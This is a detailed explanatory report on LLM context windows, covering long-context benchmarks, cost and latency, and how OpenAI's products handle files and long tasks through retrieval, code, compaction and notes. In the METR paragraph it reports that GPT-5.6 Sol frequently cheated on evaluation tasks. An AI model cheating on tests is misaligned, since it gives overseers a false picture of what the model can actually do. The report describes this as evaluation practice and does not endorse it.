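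The most direct evidence that cost limits context windows is Epoch AI's report that Google DeepMind chose not to release a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive to run. On the Llama 3.1 405B estimate, a ten-million-token prompt takes about 85 times as much computation as a million-token one. OpenAI's surcharge on long prompts suggests that they are expensive for it too. But costs have fallen since 2024, and Anthropic could afford to drop its premium for long prompts but did not lengthen its window. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the only limit on window length.

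Delay matters most when a model first reads a prompt. In November 2024, Meta engineers had Llama 3 405B read a million tokens in 77 seconds using 128 H100 chips. A prompt of 128,000 tokens took 3.8 seconds. Caching removes most of this wait from later requests. Zhu and colleagues estimated that Codex took 1.5 seconds to start responding to an input of about 12,000 tokens and 2.9 seconds for one of about 185,000. Its writing speed fell from 74 tokens per second to 55. These delays are tolerable for an agent that works for minutes at a time.

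The evidence on demand for long context varies greatly with the type of use. In ordinary chats, prompts are very short. *Denoising Surface* (2026) found a median length of 42 tokens in LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, two widely used collections of chatbot conversations. Both date from the early years of ChatGPT, when context windows were short and few people attached files.

Requests from other software are longer. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analyzed 6.12 billion requests made from April 2025 to April 2026 to a platform that hosts mostly open models. Their totals imply an average of about 5,850 input tokens per request, and the monthly median stayed in the thousands all year. Newer users tended to send longer prompts. *FineServe* (2026) also found more very long prompts than an earlier public dataset had. Neither result is strong evidence about demand for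 prompts longer than a million tokens, because many popular open models accept far fewer.

Coding agents come much closer to the limit. Zhu and colleagues give the number of cached tokens that each model call reused:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median | 126,180 | 115,584 |
| 90th percentile | 467,082 | 201,600 |
| 99th percentile | 918,111 | 231,040 |
| Calls above 256,000 | 33,257 of 140,338 | 6 of 216,823 |

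The median call lengths are similar, but almost a quarter of the Claude Code calls were longer than nearly all the Codex calls, because Codex had an input limit of about 272,000 tokens for most of the period. These developers used longer sessions when the software allowed them. However, the figures may overstate how much a longer window would help, since the developers were a small group of researchers recording their own work, and agents accumulate text whether or not they still need it.

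Some uses would need much more than a million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a million can hold only about half an hour of screenshots, taken twice per second, from an agent operating a computer. Ten million would hold almost six hours.

Prices for small models also suggest that cost isn't the only limit on context length. At 85 times the current price of a 900,000-token prompt, a nine-million-token prompt to GPT-6 Luna would cost about $15, less than GPT-6 Astra's users already pay for 900,000 tokens. Some customers could afford that, but OpenAI doesn't offer it. One possible reason is that models become less accurate as their input grows, which would make the extra tokens worth less than they cost.

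## How much of a long context window can the models use?

The usable part of the context window grew a great deal in 2026. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra came out six months apart with the same advertised window of 1,050,000 tokens, but they performed very differently in one of OpenAI's tests, where the model has to pick out one of eight similar passages in a long conversation. With 512,000 to a million tokens of text, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%.

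It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond finding a passage. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.1% at a million tokens on a harder test, in which the model has to follow a chain of links through the text, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra don't include that test.

### Searching for one fact

The simplest measure of effective length is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which the developer Greg Kamradt published in 2023. A tester inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text and asks the model a question that only that sentence answers. The tester then repeats this with longer texts and records the accuracy at each length.

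Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) includes a typical example, with essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. The question is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle is a sentence saying that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week. The question and the needle share most of their important words, so the model can find the needle by matching words. By 2025, leading models scored almost perfectly on this kind of test.

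*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found problems at much shorter lengths. The researchers gave models a question and 20 Wikipedia passages, about 4,000 tokens in all. Only one passage contained the answer, and they varied its position. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when that passage came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it was tenth. With no passages, it got 56.1% right, slightly more than when the answer was in the middle.

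*RULER*, which Hsieh, Sun and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, added harder tasks, for a total of 13. In one of them, a line sets X1 to 12345, a distant line sets X2 equal to X1, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345. The researchers defined effective length as the longest input at which a model's average score stayed above 85.6%, the score of the small open model Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000, and its effective length was 64,000 tokens, half its window. All 17 models tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half exceeded 85.6% at that length.

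*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the matching words between the question and the needle. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score. Chroma objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind, so the test mixes two skills. But GPT-4o had the same knowledge at every length, so the longer text must have caused the drop.

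Chroma's July 2025 study tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, keeping the task the same and changing only the amount of text around it. Accuracy fell as the text got longer in every experiment, and it fell faster when the question and the needle had less in common. Near misses, such as a sentence about the best writing tip from a college professor, also lowered accuracy, and their effect grew with length. When near misses were present, the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could not find an answer.

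Two of the results are hard to explain. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences than when it left the essays intact. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, the needle's position made no notable difference, perhaps because the models were newer or the task was easier.

Chroma also ran a test closer to everyday use, with 306 questions about a user's past chats. Each model answered them twice, once with the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. Chroma makes retrieval software, an alternative to filling a long window, so this result suits its business, but it released the code so others can repeat the experiments.

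### MRCR and GraphWalks

OpenAI now reports long-context results mainly on two tests, both of which it released as public datasets in 2025.

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is based on a design that Google researchers published in 2024. The input is a long conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing and repeats some of the requests. Suppose the user asks for a poem about tapirs eight times, with hundreds of other requests in between. The last request, in an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, is "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The model has to work out which poem came second and copy it, and it can't do this by matching words alone because all eight poems are about tapirs.

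This is the 8-needle version, in which the model must distinguish the right poem from seven wrong ones. The 2-needle version has only one wrong poem and is much easier. In the public dataset, the score depends on how closely the answer matches the correct text, so 74% is an average degree of match, not the share of perfect answers.

In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of links between nodes that have random strings of characters as names. A miniature version could look like this:

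A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, F → B

In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, the model starts at one node and follows the links outward, one level at a time. For example, the nodes two steps from A are D and E. In the parents task, the model lists every node that links to a given one, so the parents of B are A and F. The usual score, F1, combines the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model lists. In the BFS example, an answer of "D" alone contains no mistakes but misses half of the nodes, so its F1 is 67%.

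BFS is harder than MRCR in that the model must find the links from A to work out that it needs those from B and C, so a mistake at the first step spoils every later step. However, a longer list also means a bigger graph, which Chroma notes makes it difficult to separate the effect of length from that of a harder problem.

### Epoch AI's 80%-accuracy length

Epoch AI combined two tests, 2-needle MRCR and Fiction.liveBench, into a single figure for effective length, which is the input length at which a model's accuracy falls to 80%. Fiction.liveBench has questions about stories of up to 192,000 tokens. The results cover models released between September 2024 and June 2025.

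Each model has scores at only a few lengths, so Epoch AI fits a straight line through them, using a logarithmic scale for length. Suppose a model scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and 85% at 10,000. It loses 10 points with each tenfold increase, so it loses the next 5 points over half a step on that scale:

10,000 × 10^0.5 ≈ 32,000 tokens

If the model had scored 86% at 10,000 tokens, the estimate would be about 46,000. A one-point difference in accuracy changes the estimate by almost half, so only large differences between models are meaningful.

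Some of the differences are very large:

| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | 80%-accuracy length (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 128,000 | 6,746 | 5% |
| o1 | 200,000 | 19,614 | 10% |
| o3 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |

GPT-4.1's window is five times as long as o3's, but the longest texts on which o3 reached 80% accuracy were about 50 times as long as GPT-4.1's. Choosing between the two by window size would therefore have meant picking the worse model for tasks like these. Scout, which has the longest window of all, reached 80% accuracy only on texts of about a page.

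o3 most likely leads because it reasons before answering. Epoch AI lists some Claude models both with and without reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80%-accuracy length rises from 2,341 tokens to 11,250 when it can use 8,000 tokens for reasoning, and Claude Opus 4's rises from 2,530 to 10,562. The advertised window is the same either way. A model that reasons can, for instance, list the tapir poems in order before it copies one.

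Epoch AI reported that the input length at which top models reach 80% accuracy had risen more than 250-fold in nine months, while advertised windows were growing about 30-fold per year. Effective length probably did grow faster, but the 250-fold figure is fragile. The best model in September 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had an 80%-accuracy length of 6,855 tokens. The best in June 2025, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 876,930, which is 128 times as long. Without that version, the longest would have been 141,892 tokens, a 21-fold increase.

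The choice of models also affects the trend. Epoch AI fits the trend to every model that ranked among the ten best when it came out, but in late 2024 it had scores for fewer than ten models. Models with 80%-accuracy lengths of 57 and 76 tokens therefore count among the ten best, which lowers the starting point and makes the growth look steeper. Epoch AI gives a range of 200-fold to 20,000-fold per year and says the rate is hard to estimate precisely.

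The figures for single models can be unstable. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears four times within three months, with lengths of 122,505, 13,643, 25,747 and 876,930 tokens. The first two versions have the same date in their names, but their lengths differ ninefold. Some models have results for only one of the two tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing result from the other, although the two tests agree only loosely. For the best models, it also had to extrapolate beyond the longest story in Fiction.liveBench.

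On 8-needle MRCR, a harder test, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Its effective length is therefore about 8,000 tokens on this test, compared with about 877,000 on the easier one.

### Scores since March 2026

Epoch AI's figures stop before GPT-5, but OpenAI has published 8-needle MRCR scores for most of the main releases since GPT-5.2. The table combines the results from its launch posts for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra:

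| Input (tokens) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4K–8K | 98.2% | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 64K–128K | 85.6% | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – |
| 128K–256K | 77.0% | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 256K–512K | – | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512K–1M | – | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.2's scores end at 256,000 tokens because it accepted only 272,000 tokens of input. GPT-5.4 was about as accurate at the lengths both models could handle, but much less accurate in the new part of its window. OpenAI had lengthened the window faster than it improved the model's use of it. GPT-5.5 closed much of that gap seven weeks later with the same API limit.

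With 80% as the threshold, the effective length on this test is 128,000 tokens for GPT-5.4, 512,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and about a million for GPT-6 Astra. These lengths are rough, since a threshold of 79% would double the figure for GPT-5.4. The scores also vary by a few points for no obvious reason. For example, GPT-5.5 did worse at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens than at twice that length.

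Part of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting, while the scores for GPT-6 Astra are its best at any setting. GPT-5.6 introduced a setting above "xhigh", called "max". A user who runs Astra at low effort to save money may not get 96.3%.

The GraphWalks scores improved at different times:

| GraphWalks task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
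|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BFS, 256K | 62.5% | 73.7% | 90.7% |
| BFS, 1M | 9.4% | 45.4% | 77.1% |
| Parents, 256K | 82.8% | 90.1% | – |
| Parents, 1M | 44.4% | 58.5% | – |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the MRCR score at the longest inputs did not change, but the BFS score at a million tokens rose by almost 32 points. The two scores also differ for Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI lists it at 51.2% on BFS at a million tokens, ahead of GPT-5.5, but at 41.3% on the longest MRCR inputs, far behind GPT-5.5's 74.0%. Finding the right passage, which MRCR tests, and following a chain of links, which BFS tests, seem to be partly separate skills.

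OpenAI's GPT-5.4 launch post from March gives that model a BFS score of 21.4% on inputs from 256,000 to a million tokens, while the 9.4% in the April table is for a million. At a million tokens, the score rose eightfold from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 77.1%. Comparing Sol's score with the March figure would make the rise look less than fourfold. The parents scores are even harder to compare, because OpenAI reported accuracy in March and F1, which gives credit for incomplete answers, in April. The March score was 32.4% for the wider range, lower than the 44.4% in April for the longest inputs alone.

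Other developers' million-token models varied just as much. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compiled 8-needle MRCR scores near a million tokens: 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 scored much lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at 32.2% in OpenAI's April table. The test settings may have differed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. In OpenAI's July table, Claude Mythos 5 scored 79.4% on BFS at a million tokens, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

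### From finding text to reasoning about it

When GPT-6 Astra came out, Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long context. This is a fair reading of the scores for finding a passage. A lawyer looking for one clause in 2,000 pages can expect Astra to find it far more often than GPT-5.4 would have in March.

Many long documents call for more than one passage, though, and small error rates add up. Suppose a task depends on 20 contract clauses, and the model finds each one 96.3% of the time, independently of the others:

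0.963^20 ≈ 47% chance of finding all 20

At GPT-5.5's 74.0%, the chance would be about 0.2%, so Astra's improvement is very large even on this measure. The real chance may be higher than 47%, since clauses in a contract are usually easier to tell apart than eight poems on one subject. But after finding the clauses, the model also has to notice that two of them conflict or that a third is missing, and MRCR doesn't test either.

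Earlier tests are another reason for caution. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on short NoLiMa texts but scored 30 points lower at 32,000 tokens, at a time when simple needle tests made long context look solved. A model trained on artificial long-text tasks could also do better on MRCR than on real documents, though nothing suggests that OpenAI trained Astra on MRCR itself.

The GraphWalks results are evidence against the most skeptical view, that the models have only become better at searching. BFS takes several steps that depend on earlier ones, and the score at a million tokens rose from 9.4% to 77.1% in four months. But a list of random links is very different from a contract or a novel, which the model also has to interpret.

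Results on realistic work have improved much less than the search scores. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the score on the longest MRCR tests doubled, while the score on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about a large archive of US Treasury documents, rose from 53.2% to 54.1%. The score on Expert-SWE, a set of coding tasks that take people a median of 20 hours, rose from 68.5% to 73.1%. OpenAI reported all these scores in the same post. One possible explanation is that the models rarely had more than 256,000 tokens in the window on these tasks, in which case better accuracy at a million tokens would hardly matter.

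Independent results for the GPT-6 models fit the same pattern but are less specific. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61, even though GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5 points higher on the longest MRCR test. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In April the index included AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, but each question had roughly 100,000 tokens of text, about a tenth of the window. A gain in the combined score could also come from any of the other tests.

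Long agent sessions put different demands on the window because the text builds up gradually from the model's own reasoning, actions and tool results, and the model has to learn from it along the way. The evaluation group METR (2026) estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), with cheating counted as failure, as is usual for METR. Sol cheated so often that counting those attempts as successes would raise the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Both estimates are for the model and its harness together, so they can't isolate how well the model uses a long window.

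The effect of the harness is easier to see in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions in which the player has to work out the rules by trying things. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and, as the history grew, its oldest actions too, so Sol had trouble learning from what it had already tried. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning and summarized long histories. Willison reports that the second run also cost less, $19,000 compared with $26,000. The model and its advertised window were the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference came from what the harness kept in the window.

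## What happens to attached files and long tasks that do not fit in the window?

ChatGPT accepts text documents of up to two million tokens, but GPT-6.2 Astra can take in at most 922,000 at once, and quick answers on the free plan have a window of 27,000. When a document is too long, the software around the model passes on part of it, such as the opening pages or the passages that best match the question. When a long task fills the window, the software replaces earlier steps with a shorter version, saves notes or gives parts of the work to other agents.

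OpenAI's products can therefore work on far more material than its models can process in one request. But the model may never receive something the task requires, and the user often has no way of knowing.

### File uploads since 2023

At first, ChatGPT users who wanted help with a document had to paste its text into the chat. OpenAI began to change this in March 2023, when it offered people on a waitlist Code Interpreter, a version of ChatGPT that could run Python programs on uploaded files. Later releases added more ways to reach a file:

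| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Code Interpreter opens to all Plus subscribers |
| November 2023 | Users can build GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT with their own knowledge files |
| May 2024 | Uploads directly from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive |
| December 2024 | Projects, which keep related chats and files together |
| May and June 2025 | Deep research, which writes long reports with citations, can search GitHub, SharePoint, Dropbox, Google Drive, Gmail and other services |
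| August and September 2026 | Chats can open files from Google Drive, Box, Dropbox and SharePoint without an upload |
| October 2026 | Audio uploads on paid plans |

Each Google Drive upload in 2024 copied one file the user had picked. With the connections of 2025, ChatGPT could search a whole company drive, so the user no longer had to know which document held the answer. Some connections can now also make changes. In June 2026, the connection to Slack, a workplace chat service, became able to upload files and create reminders as well as search messages, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026).

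In November 2023, OpenAI gave developers retrieval as part of the Assistants API, an interface for building assistants. The API also stored conversations in threads that OpenAI called "infinitely long". GPT-4 Turbo, released the same day, had a window of 128,000 tokens, so the software still had to choose which part of a long thread to give the model.

OpenAI has since begun to retire both November 2023 products. It scheduled the Assistants API to shut down on August 26, 2026, and moved its file search to the newer Responses API. As of October 26, many Enterprise customers could no longer create custom GPTs, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), which direct them to plugins instead.

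### Limits on size and number

OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* lists these limits:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Text document | 512 MB and 2 million tokens |
| Spreadsheet | about 50 MB, with no token limit |
| Image | 20 MB |
| Upload rate | 80 files every 3 hours, or 3 per day on the free plan |
| Files in a project | 5 on Free, 25 on Go and Plus, 40 on higher plans |
| Files in a custom GPT | 20 |
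| Total storage | 25 GB per user, 100 GB per organization |

A Plus subscriber's project can hold 25 documents of two million tokens each. That makes 50 million tokens, about 195 times the plan's 256,000-token window for reasoning models.

The API's limits depend on how the developer uses the files. A request can include at most 50 MB of files for the model to read directly, according to OpenAI's *File inputs*. For files that the software will search, OpenAI's *Retrieval* gives a limit of 512 MB and five million tokens each. A project can store 2.5 TB in total, according to OpenAI's *Upload file*. At four characters per token, that much plain English text is about 625 billion tokens, or roughly 600,000 times GPT-6.2 Astra's window.

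ChatGPT can also accept a file that the chosen model can't use. It accepts audio files of up to 512 MB, but GPT-6 Instant can only transcribe recordings of up to six minutes. The newer GPT-6.2 can't transcribe uploaded audio in ordinary chats.

### Four routes for a 2,000-page file

Suppose a lawyer has a 2,000-page case file in one PDF, about 800,000 tokens of text, and four questions about it. When did the inspector sign the safety certificate? Which witnesses changed their accounts? How many invoices were for more than $10,000? What does the diagram of the accident show?

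The file can reach the model by four routes, which differ greatly in how much of it they deliver:

| Route | Tokens that reach the model | Input cost with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full text | 800,000 | $12.80 |
| Retrieval | up to 16,000 per search | $0.13 |
| Code | often under 1,000 | under $0.01 |
| Text and page images | about 2.3 million, too many to fit | – |

#### Full text

Through the API, GPT-6.2 Astra can take the whole text and still have room for 122,000 tokens of other input. The lawyer's developer would have to extract the text first, because the API adds an image of every page when it receives a PDF. Sending the whole text is the best way to answer the question about the witnesses, since two conflicting statements will both be in the context window even if they are 1,500 pages apart. The model may still miss the conflict, as the long-context tests showed. The extracted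 text also leaves out the diagram.

ChatGPT has smaller windows, so it combines this route with retrieval. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise places up to 110,000 tokens of attached text in the window, starting from the beginning of the document, and makes the rest available only through search. The window would hold the first 275 pages of the case file. These figures may be out of date, because the guide describes models with 128,000-token windows, half the size of Enterprise's current window for reasoning models.

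With several documents, the software first divides 55,000 tokens equally among them. It then shares out another 55,000 in proportion to the text that remains in each. For a contract of 100,000 tokens and a set of appendices of 300,000, the result is:

Contract: 27,500 + 11,600 ≈ 39,100 tokens, or 39%
Appendices: 27,500 + 43,400 ≈ 70,900 tokens, or 24%

The whole contract would have fit in the context window on its own. Adding the appendices leaves out more than half of the contract, which helps explain why OpenAI recommends uploading fewer, more focused documents.

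#### Retrieval

OpenAI's software prepares a file for retrieval before anyone asks a question. By default, it splits the file into chunks of 800 tokens, about two pages, and starts a new chunk every 400 tokens. Because the chunks overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one usually appears whole in the next. The case file produces about 2,000 chunks.

A separate model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The default list has 256 numbers, according to OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, so the software can compare two texts by the angle between their lists. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding too and looks for the chunks whose embeddings match it most closely.

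OpenAI illustrates the difference from a keyword search with the question "When did we go to the moon?":

| Text | Keyword similarity | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---:|---:|
| A statement that dates the lunar landing to July 1969 | 0% | 65% |
| A statement that Neil Armstrong was first on the moon | 27% | 43% |
| A remark about eating a delicious moon cake | 40% | 28% |

A keyword search ranks the sentence about cake first and the correct answer last. But embeddings are poor at exact strings such as invoice numbers, so OpenAI's tool runs both kinds of search and merges the two rankings. It uses a method called reciprocal rank fusion. In the usual version, each chunk gets 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) from each search, and the software adds the two numbers:

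First by meaning, 40th by keywords: 1/61 + 1/100 ≈ 0.026
Fifth in both: 1/65 + 1/65 ≈ 0.031

The second chunk wins because both searches rate it fairly highly. Developers can give one of the searches more weight.

Finally, the tool adds the best chunks to the window. For the GPT-4 and o-series models, the default was at most 20 chunks and 16,000 tokens. That is 2% of the case file, or about 1% if the chunks are neighbors and overlap. Developers can ask for fewer chunks to save tokens and time, but OpenAI's *File search* notes that this may make the answers worse.

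This works well for the certificate, because one passage contains the date and resembles the question. It can also improve accuracy by keeping irrelevant text out of the window, as in Chroma's test with past chats.

The question about the witnesses is much harder. There may be no passage like "the witness changed her account", so the model would have to search for each witness by name and compare the results. According to the Enterprise guide, ordinary GPT models search once per question, while the o-series reasoning models usually search two or three times and can use one result to choose the next search. OpenAI warns that even these models may struggle when a question needs more than three searches. It advises users who want the HR policy for every US state to ask about one state at a time.

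Summaries are another weak point, because a summary should cover the whole document and a search returns only the parts that resemble the request. The Assistants version of the tool also ignored images and did not support searching structured data such as CSV files.

#### Code

For the invoices, the model writes a short Python program that goes through all 2,000 pages, finds the totals and counts those above $10,000. The file stays on disk, and only the program's printed result enters the window.

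However, a program finds only the patterns its code describes. If one supplier writes "10.500,00" where the others write "10,500.00", the program may skip that invoice without warning. Scanned pages are a bigger problem, because they contain no text to search until other software recognizes the letters.

ChatGPT Enterprise normally uses code for spreadsheets, even when another method would work better. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to translate a spreadsheet with ten rows of text, and ChatGPT tries to use a Python translation library, which is less accurate than the model's own translation. OpenAI suggests exporting the sheet to a text format first.

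When developers attach a spreadsheet directly in the API, however, the model gets up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, along with a generated summary and information about the column headings. In a sheet with 50,000 rows, that leaves out 98% of the rows, so a total calculated from the visible ones would be wrong. For sums and charts, OpenAI recommends a tool that runs code on the whole file.

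#### Page images

The model needs an image of the page to answer the question about the diagram. For PDFs, the API has sent both the extracted text and an image of each page to GPT-4o and later models with vision.

Images take up a lot of room. In November 2023, OpenAI charged $0.00765 for a 1080 × 1080 pixel image with GPT-4 Turbo, as much as for 765 tokens of text. Newer models may count images differently, but that rate gives a rough idea of the size of the case file:

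2,000 pages × (400 + 765) tokens = 2.33 million tokens

About 790 of the 2,000 pages would fit in GPT-6.2 Astra's input. The 50 MB file size limit allows 25 KB per page, and scanned pages would usually be larger. The lawyer would have to find the page with the diagram some other way and send only that part of the file.

The number of tokens a PDF uses can also change with the model. The API's automatic setting uses low-detail page images for models before GPT-5.6 and high-detail images for GPT-5.6 and later, so the same PDF may take up more of the window after a developer switches to a newer model.

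File format and location also affect what the model can see. The API ignores pictures and charts in Word and PowerPoint files, so OpenAI recommends converting them to PDF. In ChatGPT, the model can see the charts in a PDF that the user attaches to a chat, but it may not see them if the user saves the same PDF as a project file.

### Accuracy on real documents

OfficeQA Pro tests whether a system can find figures in old US Treasury Bulletins and calculate with them. The layout of the bulletins' financial tables changed over the decades. According to *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), the test has 133 questions, each with a single correct answer. A question may need one page or more than twenty. Of the questions, 62% require calculations beyond basic arithmetic, such as fitting a line to data, and 22% require an internet search, for example to find an old exchange rate.

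GPT-5.4 scored 53.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.1%, a difference of about one question, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better at this work. In the same table, OpenAI lists 43.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both of those models have million-token windows, so window size can't explain the gap between them, though different test settings might explain part of it.

A score near 50% doesn't mean that the models fail at every stage half the time. The system has to find the right table, read the right numbers and calculate correctly, and one mistake is enough to spoil the answer. If each stage succeeded 80% of the time, the system would get about half the questions right:

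0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Only about four of the questions (3%) depend on reading a chart or figure, so the score is almost no evidence of how well models handle documents with many diagrams.

OpenAI has also published results for "OfficeQA", which are easy to confuse with these. GPT-5.4 scored 68.1% on it in March 2026, up from 63.1% for GPT-5.2. That version of the test probably included the 113 easier questions that accompany the Pro set. Comparing GPT-5.4's 68.1% with GPT-5.5's 54.1% on the Pro set would wrongly suggest a large decline.

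OmniDocBench tests only the reading stage. The model converts a page into text, and the score is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it, divided by the text's length. OpenAI reported an average error of 0.109 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, or about 11 corrections per 100 characters, compared with 0.140 for GPT-5.2. Many of these errors may be harmless differences in layout, but one wrong digit in a financial table can change the model's answer.

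### Compaction

A long task can fill the window even if every file is small. An agent that fixes software, for example, reads code, runs tests and tries changes, and each step adds text to the session. The typical Codex call that Zhu and colleagues recorded carried about 116,000 tokens of earlier material.

Compaction makes room by replacing earlier parts of the session with a shorter version. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes how this works in the API:

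1. The developer sets a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens.
2. When the session passes the threshold, OpenAI's server compresses the earlier material into a compaction item, which carries the main facts and reasoning in fewer tokens.
3. The server removes the material that the item replaces but may keep some of the original messages.
4. The model continues its work in the same response.
5. Later requests include the compaction item and whatever came after it.

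In a sample from OpenAI, the user's request for a web page stays in plain text, and an encrypted compaction item follows it.

Because the process can repeat, a session has no fixed maximum length. Suppose each round reduces 200,000 tokens to 20,000, which leaves room for 180,000 new ones. By the tenth round, the model will have processed 1.82 million tokens without having more than 200,000 in its window at once.

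Summarizing loses detail. OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component works. An agent without that information may try the same fix again. The losses add up because each round of summarizing compresses the results of the previous one. If every round kept 95% of the details that still mattered, 77% would remain after five rounds and 60% after ten.

Users can't easily check what the model has lost, because the compaction item is encrypted and OpenAI does not intend it for human readers. A harness can avoid this by asking the model for an ordinary written summary. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing models, supports both methods. According to its documentation, model developers' own compaction provides "aggressive token savings", so readable summaries may take up more room.

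In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it described as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. Training can improve compaction because a summary that omits something important leads to failure later in the task, so training favors better summaries. OpenAI said the model had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests, but that doesn't show how much the model retained.

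There is little direct evidence of how much compaction helps or hurts. GPT-6 Astra did better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that summarized long histories, but the harness also kept the model's earlier reasoning, so compaction may account for only a small part of the gain.

### Notes and searchable history

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced another way for Codex to continue after the window fills. The model keeps notes that carry over between windows, and it can still search the earlier windows. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* describes how the model can use this to recover earlier requirements, test results and tool outputs.

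This addresses two weaknesses of compaction. The notes don't have to be compressed again each time, so details survive longer. And if the model failed to write something down, it can still look for the original. Suppose an agent tries a fix in its first window and a test fails because two software libraries conflict. Four windows later, it considers the same fix. A search for either library's name can bring back the test result, even if it isn't in the notes.

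But the search helps only if something prompts the model to use it. If an agent's notes don't mention the failed fix, the agent may not search for it. Searching the agent's own history therefore has the same weakness as using retrieval on a long document to answer the lawyer's question about the witnesses.

At launch, the feature was experimental and users had to turn it on in a settings file. OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The announcement included no test scores comparing the feature with ordinary compaction, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

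### Memory between chats

Notes of this kind belong to one task, whereas ChatGPT's memory carries information from one conversation to another. OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and gave it to most Plus subscribers that April. At first, ChatGPT saved individual facts, such as a user's dietary needs, when the user asked it to or when they seemed useful. In 2025 it also began to draw on past conversations, first for paying users and then, in June, for free users.

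The software adds only a selection of the information stored in memory to each new request, so memory doesn't make the model's window longer. When the model responds, it can't use stored details that the software didn't select.

Agents can also keep the state of their work in files. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra and make progress between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer. An agent with a computer can save a half-finished spreadsheet or a list of remaining steps and reopen it days later, so it can continue the task even when the window no longer holds any of the original work.

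### Subagents

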